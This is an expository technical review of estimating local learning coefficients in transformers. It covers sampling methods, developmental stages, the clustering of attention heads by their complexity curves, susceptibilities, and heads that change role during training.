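Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and the average covers weights drawn from a distribution known as the localised posterior:

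$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss, and the second favours weights close to the checkpoint.

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the samples avoid high losses. In theory its value cancels out of the estimate. For the loss $w^2$ without the second term, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 for any $\beta$. For $w^4$ the average rise is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the same multiplication gives 1/4.

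The localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the checkpoint. If $\gamma$ is too small, the samples can escape to a better solution nearby, and the estimate may turn negative. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, recommend making $\gamma$ as small as possible without letting the samples escape.

The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which changes the weights at each step by

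$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(-n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\big) + \eta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\ell_m$ is the loss on a small batch of text, and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$. This is an ordinary training step with a pull towards the checkpoint and some noise. Because of the noise, the weights wander around the low-loss region instead of settling at its lowest point.

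Wang and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They used a step size of 0.001, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$. For each estimate, they ran four independent chains of 200 draws and averaged the loss over all 800 draws. An estimate of 3 would mean the perturbations raised the loss by 0.1 nats on average.

At these settings, even a perfect sampler would not return 1/2 for every quadratic direction. For the loss $cw^2$, including the localisation term changes the estimate to

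$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n\beta c}{2n\beta c + \gamma}$$

This gives 0.375 for $c = 10$, 0.12 for $c = 1$ and 0.015 for $c = 0.1$. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, although the exact LLC does not. In practice the estimate is closer to a count of the directions in which the loss is steep enough to contribute noticeably, and the many directions that matter only slightly add almost nothing to it.

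### Restricting the measurement to one head or one kind of text

A model's LLC doesn't reveal which component is responsible for it. Wang and colleagues refined it by limiting which weights the sampler can change, which text determines the loss, or both:

| Measure | Weights the sampler changes | Text that determines the loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | All | Training text |
| Weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) | One component, such as a head | Training text |
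| Data-refined LLC (drLLC) | All | Any chosen dataset |
| Weight- and data-refined LLC | One component | Any chosen dataset |

For weight refinement, the sampler computes its usual step but applies only the part that changes the chosen head, leaving all other weights at their checkpoint values. For data refinement, both the gradients and the average loss are computed on the chosen dataset.

Computer code provides a test of the combined measure because it often repeats variable names and syntax but contains few of the phrases that multigram heads memorise. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that switching from general text to code would raise the coefficient of induction heads and lower that of multigram heads, and both predictions held. Switching to code also distinguished the model's two induction heads, whose coefficients on general text were nearly identical at the end of training.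 The head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The reference can also be another model. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the loss with the difference between their model's predictions and those of a one-layer transformer. This isolated what each head contributed to patterns that a single layer can learn.

Weight refinement avoids one problem with comparing heads' weights directly. Multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant changes its weights but not its attention. In the LLC, this counts the same as any other change that leaves the loss unchanged.

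However, the coefficients of separate heads don't add up to that of the whole model. Suppose two heads each contribute one number to a prediction and the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. If both numbers can vary, an increase in one can make up for a decrease in the other, so only their sum matters and the LLC is 1/2. If either number is fixed, the other still has an LLC of 1/2. The two weight-refined values add up to 1, twice the LLC of the two heads together. This could easily happen with redundant heads, such as the additive induction heads that Singh and colleagues found.

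### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues had already tracked the whole-model LLC through the same training run, which lasted 50,000 steps of about 102,000 tokens each. They divided it into five stages, LM1 to LM5, wherever the LLC curve was briefly flat:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens by the end | Main development | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) | −2.33 | +26.4 |
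| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Multigrams | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.12 billion | Convergence | −0.34 | +1.77 |

To find the flat points, they smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. The boundaries therefore depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how small a slope counts as flat.

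The LLC doesn't identify what the model learned in each stage, so the researchers used other tests. By around the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the bigram statistics. In LM2 it became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, and deleting its information about token positions began to hurt its predictions. In LM3 two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token, and this continued through LM4. Two second-layer heads then developed high prefix-matching scores during LM4, and the loss gap between early and late tokens widened. The researchers found no comparable change in LM5.

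Each label describes only the most visible development in its stage. In stage LM2, for example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit were starting to write to and read from shared directions before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction.

The reason for expecting plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ data points, a Bayesian learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

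$$F = n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but an LLC lower by 50. This simpler solution has the lower free energy until $n$ reaches about 670,000. After that, the more accurate one has the lower free energy, and the learner switches to it abruptly. The learner's LLC would stay flat between such switches.

Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the comparison as an analogy. Their evidence is that the stages coincide with changes in behaviour and internal structure. That overlap is a good reason to look for new structure when the LLC changes, but it doesn't show that the geometry of the loss causes the structure to form.

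### What a fall in the LLC can mean

The LLC fell during LM3 although the model's predictions were still improving. By definition, a lower LLC means that the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss, so in this sense the model became simpler. It might have dropped memorised details that it no longer needed. Wang and colleagues consider the fall consistent with "forgetting", but avoid the word because its meaning is unclear.

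The cause of the fall in LM3 is unknown, though Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads might play a part. They have a more concrete explanation for a second model, a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input. Its LLC fell by 12.3 in one stage and 44.1 in the next, while many of its normalisation weights went to zero. As a result, the output no longer depended on many other parameters, which probably explains part of the fall.

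The fall in LM3 is also small. Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta = 21.7$, so a change of 1.57 corresponds to a change of only 0.07 nats in the average rise in loss. They found the first four stages in all five of their runs. But when Wang and colleagues trained three more models, some of the runs in their comparison had no stage in which the whole-model LLC fell. The fall also flattened out on several other datasets, which Wang and colleagues thought was more likely due to a slightly higher inverse temperature than to the data. The decline in individual heads seems more reliable, since the coefficients of multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run.

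A single head's refined local learning coefficient can fall for several reasons. The head might have lost its role or come to perform it in a simpler way, or another head might have taken over part of the work, so that errors in the first head increase the loss less. Researchers still need attention patterns and ablations to distinguish these cases.

### Comparison with curvature and ablation

A more common way to describe the loss near a checkpoint is with its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's trace is the sum of the curvature in all directions, and its rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. For $w^2$ the trace is 2, for $100w^2$ it is 200, and for $w^4$ it is zero at the minimum. The trace therefore depends on steepness, which does not affect the exact LLC, and leaves out quartic directions, which contribute to the LLC.

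Wang and colleagues calculated these measures for the same two-layer model, along with the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher trace is closely related to the Hessian trace but uses text generated by the model. They also ablated every head throughout training by replacing its output with zeros, averages, or outputs from other inputs (resampling).

| Measure | What it detected | What it missed |
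|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | The boundaries LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4, and some differences between types of head | The boundary LM2–LM3; one induction head resembled the multigram heads |
| Fisher trace | Much the same as the Hessian trace, for the whole model only | Finer changes, because it was noisier |
| Hessian rank | No clear stages | The boundaries that the other measures found |
| Ablation scores | Previous-token heads, one induction head and an unusual early role of one first-layer head | A clear distinction between the other induction head and the multigram heads |

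The Hessian trace is the closest alternative to the LLC. It is easier to tune and takes about as much compute, but its curves for individual heads were unstable and its results on code were inconclusive. The two measures also diverged late in training, when the LLC mostly levelled off but the trace kept rising. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many points, so they are unlikely to share the same errors, which makes their agreement informative.

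Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to define four stage boundaries in the regression model, and they found that Hessian measures missed three of them. Missing a boundary defined this way is a weakness only if something else also changed there.

In theory, the Hessian rank should have been a better match for the LLC, since half the rank is a lower bound on it. But measuring the rank in practice requires choosing how small a curvature counts as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold and one that changed during training. The two gave quite different curves, and they called the results inconclusive.

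Ablation measures how much the model needs a head's output, while the wrLLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the head's weights, so an important head can be simple. Ablation showed more clearly that one first-layer head behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces, but the wrLLC showed more clearly that this head ended up as a multigram head. The wrLLC also distinguished both induction heads from the rest, and Wang and colleagues found that heads of the same type have wrLLC curves of similar shape.

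At the end of training, however, ranking the heads by resampling ablation gave almost the same order as ranking them by wrLLC. This makes it harder to tell whether the estimates measure complexity or just importance. As the calculation for $cw^2$ shows, a head with a stronger effect on the loss can get a higher estimate even if its exact LLC is the same. Wang and colleagues have separate evidence for complexity, because multigram heads with higher coefficients had memorised more distinct sequences, but this is a correlation among a small number of heads in one model.

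### How far to trust the estimates

The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but mid-training checkpoints are almost certainly not minima. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this but report that their estimates were stable throughout training as long as the localisation was strong enough. They leave explaining this stability as an open problem.

Chen and Murfet (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the distribution of token sequences into patterns, or modes, ordered by strength. Under certain assumptions about the model's gradients, they prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then describes the loss on a simplified version of the text. A checkpoint might be close to a minimum of that loss even though its loss on the full text could still fall. In their account, the inverse temperature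 controls how much detail the estimate includes.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the "ad-hoc localizing term" and the long sampling runs. It replaces the loss with the divergence between the predictions of the original and perturbed models. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint automatically meets the requirement of being a minimum. But the result describes how easily the model's behaviour changes rather than how easily its loss rises.

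Another objection is that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Wang and colleagues reply that they trust only the order of the estimates. If one head's estimate is higher than another's, they expect its true value to be higher too.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested this on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row and whose exact LLC is known. In networks with up to about 100 million parameters, the samplers could recover useful information about the LLC, including how different networks rank by it. But plain SGLD, the method used for the head curves, performed worse than RMSPropSGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight. At the step sizes where plain SGLD had almost no average error, a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

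They then estimated the wrLLC of individual heads in a four-layer transformer without MLPs. Only RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training. When the step size was too large, it failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. This is a serious concern for earlier work with plain SGLD, but it doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' curves are wrong. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings for a different model, and their main findings agree with separate tests of what the heads do.

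There is also no proof that these samplers should work. Existing guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from a minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer do not meet the standard conditions.

The choice of temperature is another problem. The value with the best theoretical support is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but for 10 million samples this makes $n\beta$ about 620,000, so the sampler would need extremely small steps. Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta = 21.7$ instead. Since the temperature affects the estimates in practice, values from studies with different settings aren't comparable. Keeping the settings fixed throughout a training run should make estimates from its checkpoints comparable, but Urdshals and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis.

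A smooth curve can also be misleading. Hoogland and colleagues used the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which removes much of the visible variation but doesn't make each estimate more accurate.

### Estimates in larger models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the whole-model LLC for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As an independent check, they rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 nats. A model with a higher LLC should need finer rounding, because its low-loss region is smaller.

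Over a large range of checkpoints, the required number of values rose linearly with the estimated LLC, and a linear fit explained at least 98% of the variation. The researchers excluded checkpoints outside this range from the fit. Both quantities rise during training, so some correlation would be likely even if they were unrelated, but a linear relationship in models of very different sizes is stronger evidence of a connection than the shared rise alone.

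The absolute values are much less believable. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. In the theory that Urdshals and colleagues use, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

$$b = \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\epsilon$ is now the allowed increase in loss. With an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion weights and an increase of 0.5, this gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, although a choice between just two values already takes one bit. The formula is only approximate, but Urdshals and colleagues themselves list unrealistic values for large networks among the method's serious problems.

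These results also don't measure individual heads. A single whole-model estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU. Restricting the sampling to one head saves little compute, because every step still runs text through the entire model. If each head's estimate took equally long, following all 1,024 heads across 20 checkpoints would take about 72,000 GPU-hours.

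## Grouping heads by how they develop

In small models, attention heads with the same role tend to have similar complexity curves over training. Wang and colleagues showed this by running clustering algorithms on only the refined LLC curves of the 16 heads in their two-layer model. The resulting groups largely matched the roles the researchers had found by other means. Induction heads stood out most reliably, including in three further training runs. The evidence for finer groups is weaker. A 2026 study of a billion-parameter model found that curves of a related measure mostly rise and fall together.

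### From 16 curves to clusters

Each head has a label such as 1:6, which gives its layer and then its position in the layer, both counted from zero. Heads 0:0 to 0:7 make up the first layer, and heads 1:0 to 1:7 make up the second.

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's coefficient at a series of checkpoints over 50,000 training steps, once on general text and once on code. They joined each head's two curves end to end, giving a list of $2T$ numbers for $T$ checkpoints. They then clustered the eight heads within each layer, using four algorithms that measure similarity differently.

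Euclidean K-means compares curves checkpoint by checkpoint and puts each head in the group whose average curve is closest to its own. A second version of K-means can stretch the time axis, so two heads that go through the same rise at different times still count as similar. A third compares the shapes of the curves, ignoring their height and scale. The remaining algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with every head in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.

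The choice between Euclidean and shape-based K-means can change the groups substantially. In an invented example, three curves have the values (10, 20, 15), (20, 40, 30) and (12, 18, 16). The first curve is a Euclidean distance of about 27 from the second and 3 from the third, so Euclidean K-means would group it with the third. The shape-based version would group it with the second, which is the same curve at twice the height.

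All four algorithms leave the number of clusters to the researcher. Wang and colleagues tried every number from two to five.

### Assigning roles without the curves

To check the clusters, the researchers assigned roles to the heads without using the curves. They identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads from their attention scores. They also identified a current-token head, 0:5, which attends almost entirely to the token being processed, and classified the other 11 as multigram heads.

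To find out which predictions each head helps with, they ablated it on 100,000 samples of training text and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program compared each of these tokens with four patterns and assigned it to the first one that fit:

1. In an induction pattern, the token completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the head attends most to the position that the induction circuit would use.
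2. In a bracket pattern, the token closes something that an earlier token opened. This includes quotation marks, "neither … nor", and questions that start with "Why" and end with a question mark.
3. In a skip n-gram, the token completes a sequence with a gap from a prepared list, such as "prevent … from".
4. In an n-gram, the token ends a continuous sequence that starts at the most attended token and recurs among the head's affected tokens.

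The researchers labeled each head by the pattern that explained the most tokens, even if it explained fewer than half of them. They also inspected the tokens by hand.

| Head | Type | Predictions it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Multigram | Prepositional phrases, such as "plenty of room" |
| 0:1 | Previous-token | Repeated sequences, especially proper nouns |
| 0:2 | Multigram | N-grams, and tokens after a closing parenthesis |
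| 0:3 | Multigram | N-grams |
| 0:4 | Previous-token | Repeated sequences, especially dates and multiple spaces |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Several n-grams; its role is not fully understood |
| 0:6 | Multigram | N-grams, and tokens after a quotation |
| 0:7 | Multigram (brackets) | Nested brackets, and double spaces between sentences |
| 1:0 | Multigram | Numbers, prices, and phrases such as "year-ago" |
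| 1:1 | Multigram | Proper nouns, and "than" after "more" |
| 1:2 | Multigram | Dates and the starts of sentences |
| 1:3 | Multigram (brackets) | "Neither … nor", "most … ever", and abbreviations |
| 1:4 | Multigram | News phrases, and verb phrases such as "keep … safe" |
| 1:5 | Multigram (brackets) | Brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6 | Induction | Repeated sequences with punctuation and symbols |
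| 1:7 | Induction | Repeated sequences in ordinary prose |

Some of these labels are much more secure than others. The program recognised 98% of the affected tokens for head 1:5 as bracket patterns, but only 23.4% for head 0:7. Manual inspection suggested that the program had missed many bracket-like tokens there. The researchers also compiled the list of verb phrases by reading the affected tokens, so the search for skip n-grams was partly tailored to this model.

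### How well the clusters match the roles

With two clusters for the second-layer heads, three of the four algorithms put the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 in one cluster and the six multigram heads in the other. The fourth algorithm, which stretches the time axis, grouped the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads, but separated the two types when allowed three clusters.

With four clusters, every algorithm except the shape-based one divided the second layer into the same pairs: the induction heads, the bracket heads, heads 1:0 and 1:4, and heads 1:1 and 1:2. Wang and colleagues found no obvious reason in their analysis of affected tokens for separating the last two pairs, although heads 1:1 and 1:2 both help predict the spaces between sentences. With five clusters, three of the algorithms separated the two induction heads from each other.

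In the first layer, all four algorithms produced the same two clusters. One contained the previous-token heads and the current-token head, and the other contained the five multigram heads. (The paper's text places head 0:0 in the first group, but its published lists of cluster members place it in the second.) With three clusters, Euclidean and shape-based K-means separated the current-token head from the previous-token heads, which matches the assigned types exactly. The other two algorithms split the multigram heads, putting 0:6 and 0:7 in a group of their own.

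### Complexity and memorised sequences

Wang and colleagues counted the distinct bracket pairs, skip n-grams and n-grams among the 1,000 tokens that each head affected most. Multigram heads with higher final coefficients had memorised more distinct sequences. In the second layer, the induction and bracket heads had the fewest distinct sequences and relatively low coefficients.

This makes sense if the coefficient measures complexity. A short rule can describe a head that copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, and a bracket head needs only a small set of opening and closing tokens. A head that completes hundreds of unrelated phrases needs a much longer description.

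But the count measures variety only among the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsen most when the head is ablated, so it can miss some of what the head has memorised. If a few common phrases accounted for most of those tokens, the head would get a low count even if it also completed many rarer phrases. With only 11 multigram heads, a few such cases could change the correlation considerably.

### Two induction heads, several thousand steps apart

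The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, end up about equally complex on general text, but 1:6 has the higher coefficient on code. The curve for 1:7 on code also peaks several thousand steps, or several hundred million tokens, before the curve for 1:6.

Wang and colleagues checked this timing with Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score. They ablated one induction head at every checkpoint, so any remaining improvement had to come largely from the other. With head 1:7 ablated, the score improved around when head 1:6's code curve peaked, and ablating head 1:6 instead gave the corresponding result for head 1:7. When they measured the complexity of both heads together, the peak on code coincided with the end of the score's improvement in the intact model.

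The timing evidence is fairly strong because the score depends on the model's predictions, not the weight-sampling method. It also shows that what looks like a single induction phase in the whole model can contain two separate events.

The evidence that head 1:6 specializes in code is weaker. It consists mainly of the higher coefficient and the punctuation and symbols in the sequences that the head helps predict. The researchers suggest that code in the training data may have shaped the head. Testing this would require retraining the model with less code, or using the method of Chen, Luo and Pan to trace the head to individual training examples.

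### Other training runs and a larger model

Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same settings but different random seeds. Each model had one current-token head, but the number of induction heads varied. They assigned the heads from these models to the shape-based clusters from the original run instead of fitting new clusters.

| Run | Induction heads | Previous-token heads | Second layer, two clusters | First layer, three clusters |
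|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1:6, 1:7 | 0:1, 0:4 | Matches types | Matches types |
| Seed 2 | 1:0 | 0:1 | Matches types | Another head joins the current-token head |
| Seed 3 | 1:6 | 0:4 | Matches types | Four multigram heads join the current-token head |
| Seed 4 | 1:1, 1:3 | 0:0, 0:3 | Matches types | Matches types |

The induction cluster transferred to all three new runs. In each, it contained every induction head and no other heads, whether the original clustering had used two, three, four or five clusters. Choosing the same number of heads at random (one of eight in two of the runs and two of eight in the third) would identify the induction heads in all three runs about once in 1,800 attempts.

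The first-layer clusters transferred less well. They were completely right only for seed 4, and for seed 3 even the division into two clusters failed. The researchers did not test the finer groups in the new runs, because they classified the remaining heads only as multigram heads and did not separate out the bracket heads.

Each run had as many previous-token heads as induction heads. Four runs are too few to tell whether the two counts are linked, and Singh and colleagues found that one previous-token head can provide input to several induction heads.

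The researchers also tested the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using the percentage difference between each head's coefficient on code and on general text. In layer 2, the one head with a very different value from the rest was the model's only previous-token head. In layer 3, the heads formed two groups by the end of training. Prefix-matching scores confirmed that the group with higher values consisted of induction heads, with head 3:2 as an exception. This extends the method to a model with MLPs, although it compares two kinds of text instead of clustering whole curves.

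### Do heads that compute differently develop differently?

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that they do. The conclusion is convincing for induction heads, but the match between clusters and types is less impressive than it appears, because "multigram" covers every head that doesn't belong to another type. A perfect match in the second layer therefore only means that the algorithm separated the induction heads from everything else.

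Clusters match roles less closely among the multigram heads. Heads 1:3 and 1:5 share a cluster, although one handles constructions such as "neither … nor" and the other handles brackets and quotation marks. The clustering also separates 1:0 and 1:4 from 1:1 and 1:2 without a clear difference in their roles. The two induction heads have nearly the same role but form thousands of steps apart. A difference between two heads' curves is therefore a good reason to look for a difference in their roles, but doesn't establish that there is one.

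The number of clusters is another weak point. The researchers chose it by eye, using three or four for the first layer and two or four for the second. They also computed three standard indices of cluster quality, but these gave little guidance. For the first layer with three clusters, the division that matched the types had a silhouette score of 0.43 and a Calinski–Harabasz index of 10.5. The rival division, which split the multigram heads, did better on both, with 0.48 and 20.4. Only the third index, Davies–Bouldin, favoured the matching division.

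Wang and colleagues reply that these indices are designed for larger datasets, and that an index based on Euclidean distance may be unsuitable when the shape of a curve matters most. That is reasonable with eight curves per layer, but it leaves no objective way to choose the number of clusters from the original run. A better reply is that the new runs add 24 heads per layer, and the induction cluster transferred to them regardless of how many clusters the researchers had chosen.

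The researchers report that shape-based clustering worked well even on the general-text curves alone, where it performed best of the four algorithms. Its success therefore doesn't seem to depend on the code curves, which might have made the task too easy because the researchers expected code to raise the coefficients of induction heads.

The curves might also reflect how important each head is rather than how it computes, since complexity and ablation rank the heads almost identically at the end of training. However, the shape-based algorithm ignores the height of the curves and still separated the induction heads, including head 1:6, which ablation did not clearly distinguish. Importance therefore probably explains only part of the pattern.

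Another problem is that the labels describe what heads do at the end of training, while the curves cover the whole run. Some heads had a different role earlier, so the final label fits only part of their history. A harder test would be to cluster the curves using only the data up to an early checkpoint and check whether the groups predict the heads' final types. Because the curves start out similar and diverge gradually, this would also show how early a head's final type can be detected.

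### Grouping heads by their response to data

The code experiment compared heads on two kinds of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extend this idea to individual tokens. Their measure, susceptibility, describes how a head's expected loss would respond if a particular token became slightly more common in the data. For head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, it is

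$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in overall loss when the sampler perturbs the head's weights, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the overall loss. The researchers then subtract each head's average over all tokens. A negative result means that perturbations which harm the model overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably supports the prediction. A positive result means that harmful perturbations tend to make the token more likely, so the head probably suppresses it.

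The sign can depend on context. Head 1:7 supports a slash in phrases such as "saving/committing" but suppresses one inside a web address. An average over all slashes would hide this difference.

Baker and colleagues measured the heads of the same 3-million-parameter model near the end of training, on 20,000 tokens from each of a range of text collections. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation:

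| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Heads it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | None; all heads respond alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit from all other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly the bracket heads |

The first component mostly reflects where words start and end, and all the heads share it. The second has one sign for heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 and the opposite sign for the remaining 11. In both layers, most of the algorithms found this same division when they split the complexity curves into two clusters. The division also recurred in all four training runs. The third component picks out the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, but also head 1:4, whose part in it is unclear.

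The second component accounts for little of the variation, and it would be easy to dismiss as noise if it had appeared in only one run. The researchers analysed the layers separately, so the link between them comes from the text, with the component contrasting repeated sequences with the ends of words in both layers.

The induction circuit supports the completion of repeated sequences, while the multigram heads tend to suppress it, a difference the complexity curves could not show. The susceptibilities of the second-layer multigram heads also rise with text length, which fits this account because longer texts contain more repeated pairs.

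Baker and colleagues recovered the main division from a single late checkpoint, which weakens one argument for tracking heads through training. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads without seeing how the curves evolved, but that history seems unnecessary for finding the induction circuit. It is still needed to determine when the circuit formed.

The two studies are not fully independent, because they share a model, several authors and a sampling method whose settings can affect the results. Susceptibilities also barely correlate with the change in loss on the same tokens after an ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means ablation doesn't confirm them token by token.

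Two follow-up studies group tokens by how the heads respond to them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes each token by its susceptibilities and maps the tokens at successive checkpoints using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. The maps show the induction circuit developing, along with a structure that earlier work had not found. The same kinds of tokens tend to appear in the same parts of the map in all four training runs. This makes runs easier to compare, because head 1:6 in one run has no particular counterpart in another.

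*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) finds 510 interpretable groups of tokens in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The groups remain coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is evidence that larger models respond to many of the same patterns, but not that roles are distributed among their heads in the same way.

Cost limits how far researchers can take this approach. Baker and colleagues spent about \$2,000 to measure all 384 heads of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at a single checkpoint, and about \$5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. At those prices, measuring 20 checkpoints would cost about \$40,000 for the smaller model and \$100,000 for the larger one. Baker and colleagues also don't expect principal component analysis alone to be enough for larger models, which respond to more complex patterns.

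### Shared trends in a billion-parameter model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide the most direct test of whether these ideas extend to larger models. They studied all 128 heads and 16 MLPs of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia at all 154 checkpoints. They used ablations and other interventions to identify a circuit of 16 heads and 10 MLPs that predicts closing brackets, before measuring the geometry of the loss around each component.

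At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Each component's history was recorded as its Fisher trace across checkpoints, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the component's weights move. Changes in a component's Fisher trace between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. Replacing the component's own ablation curve with the median curve of all components lowered the correlation only to 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares.

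Across pairs of components, the median rank correlation was 0.91 between Fisher curves and 0.47 between ablation curves. If refined LLC curves behave similarly in large models, clustering by shape would have to rely on small departures from a common trend.

A count of the directions in which the loss constrains a component's weights is closer to the theoretical LLC and was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the median. But it hardly followed the growth of the components in the bracket circuit, where the correlation was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more influential along directions that the loss already constrains, which adds nothing to the count. A head could therefore become much more important to a circuit while its complexity curve stays almost flat.

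They also found that the standard sampling method, at its usual settings, moved each weight in this model by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, so the resulting estimates no longer describe the region close to the checkpoint. This doesn't invalidate the curves for the two-layer model, but it means researchers can't reuse the method as is on a large one.

Comparing each head's coefficient on two kinds of text may work better at this scale than clustering its raw curve, because it removes any trend that affects both texts equally. This comparison already separated most of the induction heads from their neighbours in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

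## Heads that change their role

Some attention heads lose one role and acquire another during training. The clearest examples come from the two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied, where first-layer heads switched from completing memorised phrases to supplying information to the second layer. In Pythia models, many function vector heads looked like induction heads earlier in training, but it is less certain that they gave up induction. In OLMo-7B, heads frequently enter and leave the circuits that recall facts, though much of this switching could come from how the study defines a role.

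### What would show a role change

Showing that a head changed from role A to role B takes four results. A researcher has to ablate the head at an early and a late checkpoint, and each time measure the damage to both functions:

| History of the head | Harms A early | Harms A late | Harms B early | Harms B late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from A to B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Added B to A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
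| Always did both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost A and gained nothing | Yes | No | No | No |

Finding no damage when a head is removed is weaker evidence about its role than finding damage, because another head may do the same job and make up for the loss. The case for a role change is therefore stronger if the head's attention or output has also changed.

### First-layer heads that stopped completing phrases

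Wang and colleagues come closest to this standard with head 0:7. They ablated it at step 8,500 (about 0.87 billion tokens) and again at step 50,000, the end of training. Each time, they listed the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most.

At step 8,500, the list for head 0:7 included the endings of words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation", which this model splits into several tokens. The head also helped complete "than" after "more". By the end of training, its list included none of those word endings, and head 1:1 had taken over completing "than". Ablating 0:7 then mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, which it had not done earlier.

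These lists cover both functions at both checkpoints, but they rank tokens against each other, so a token can drop off the list even if the head still helps to predict it. Suppose that ablating the head raises the loss on the end of "Fitzgerald" by 2 nats at both checkpoints. If ablation at the later checkpoint also raises the loss on 1,000 bracket tokens by 3 nats each, those tokens rank higher and "Fitzgerald" can drop off the list. Measuring the effect of ablation on the same words at both checkpoints would avoid this problem.

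The history of head 0:0 is less clear. At step 8,500, its attention tended to spread over all the single spaces earlier in the text. Ablating it did much more damage than ablating the other first-layer multigram heads, and this difference disappeared only in the last stage of training, when 0:0 became an ordinary multigram head. It evidently did something unusual before then, but the researchers don't know what the model used the spaces for, so they can't test whether the head lost that function.

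Head 0:0 also predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" at step 8,500. By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, although it had shown no sign of involvement earlier. Head 0:0 still completed memorised sequences, but its role had narrowed, and it now predicted "ago" only where it finishes a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago".

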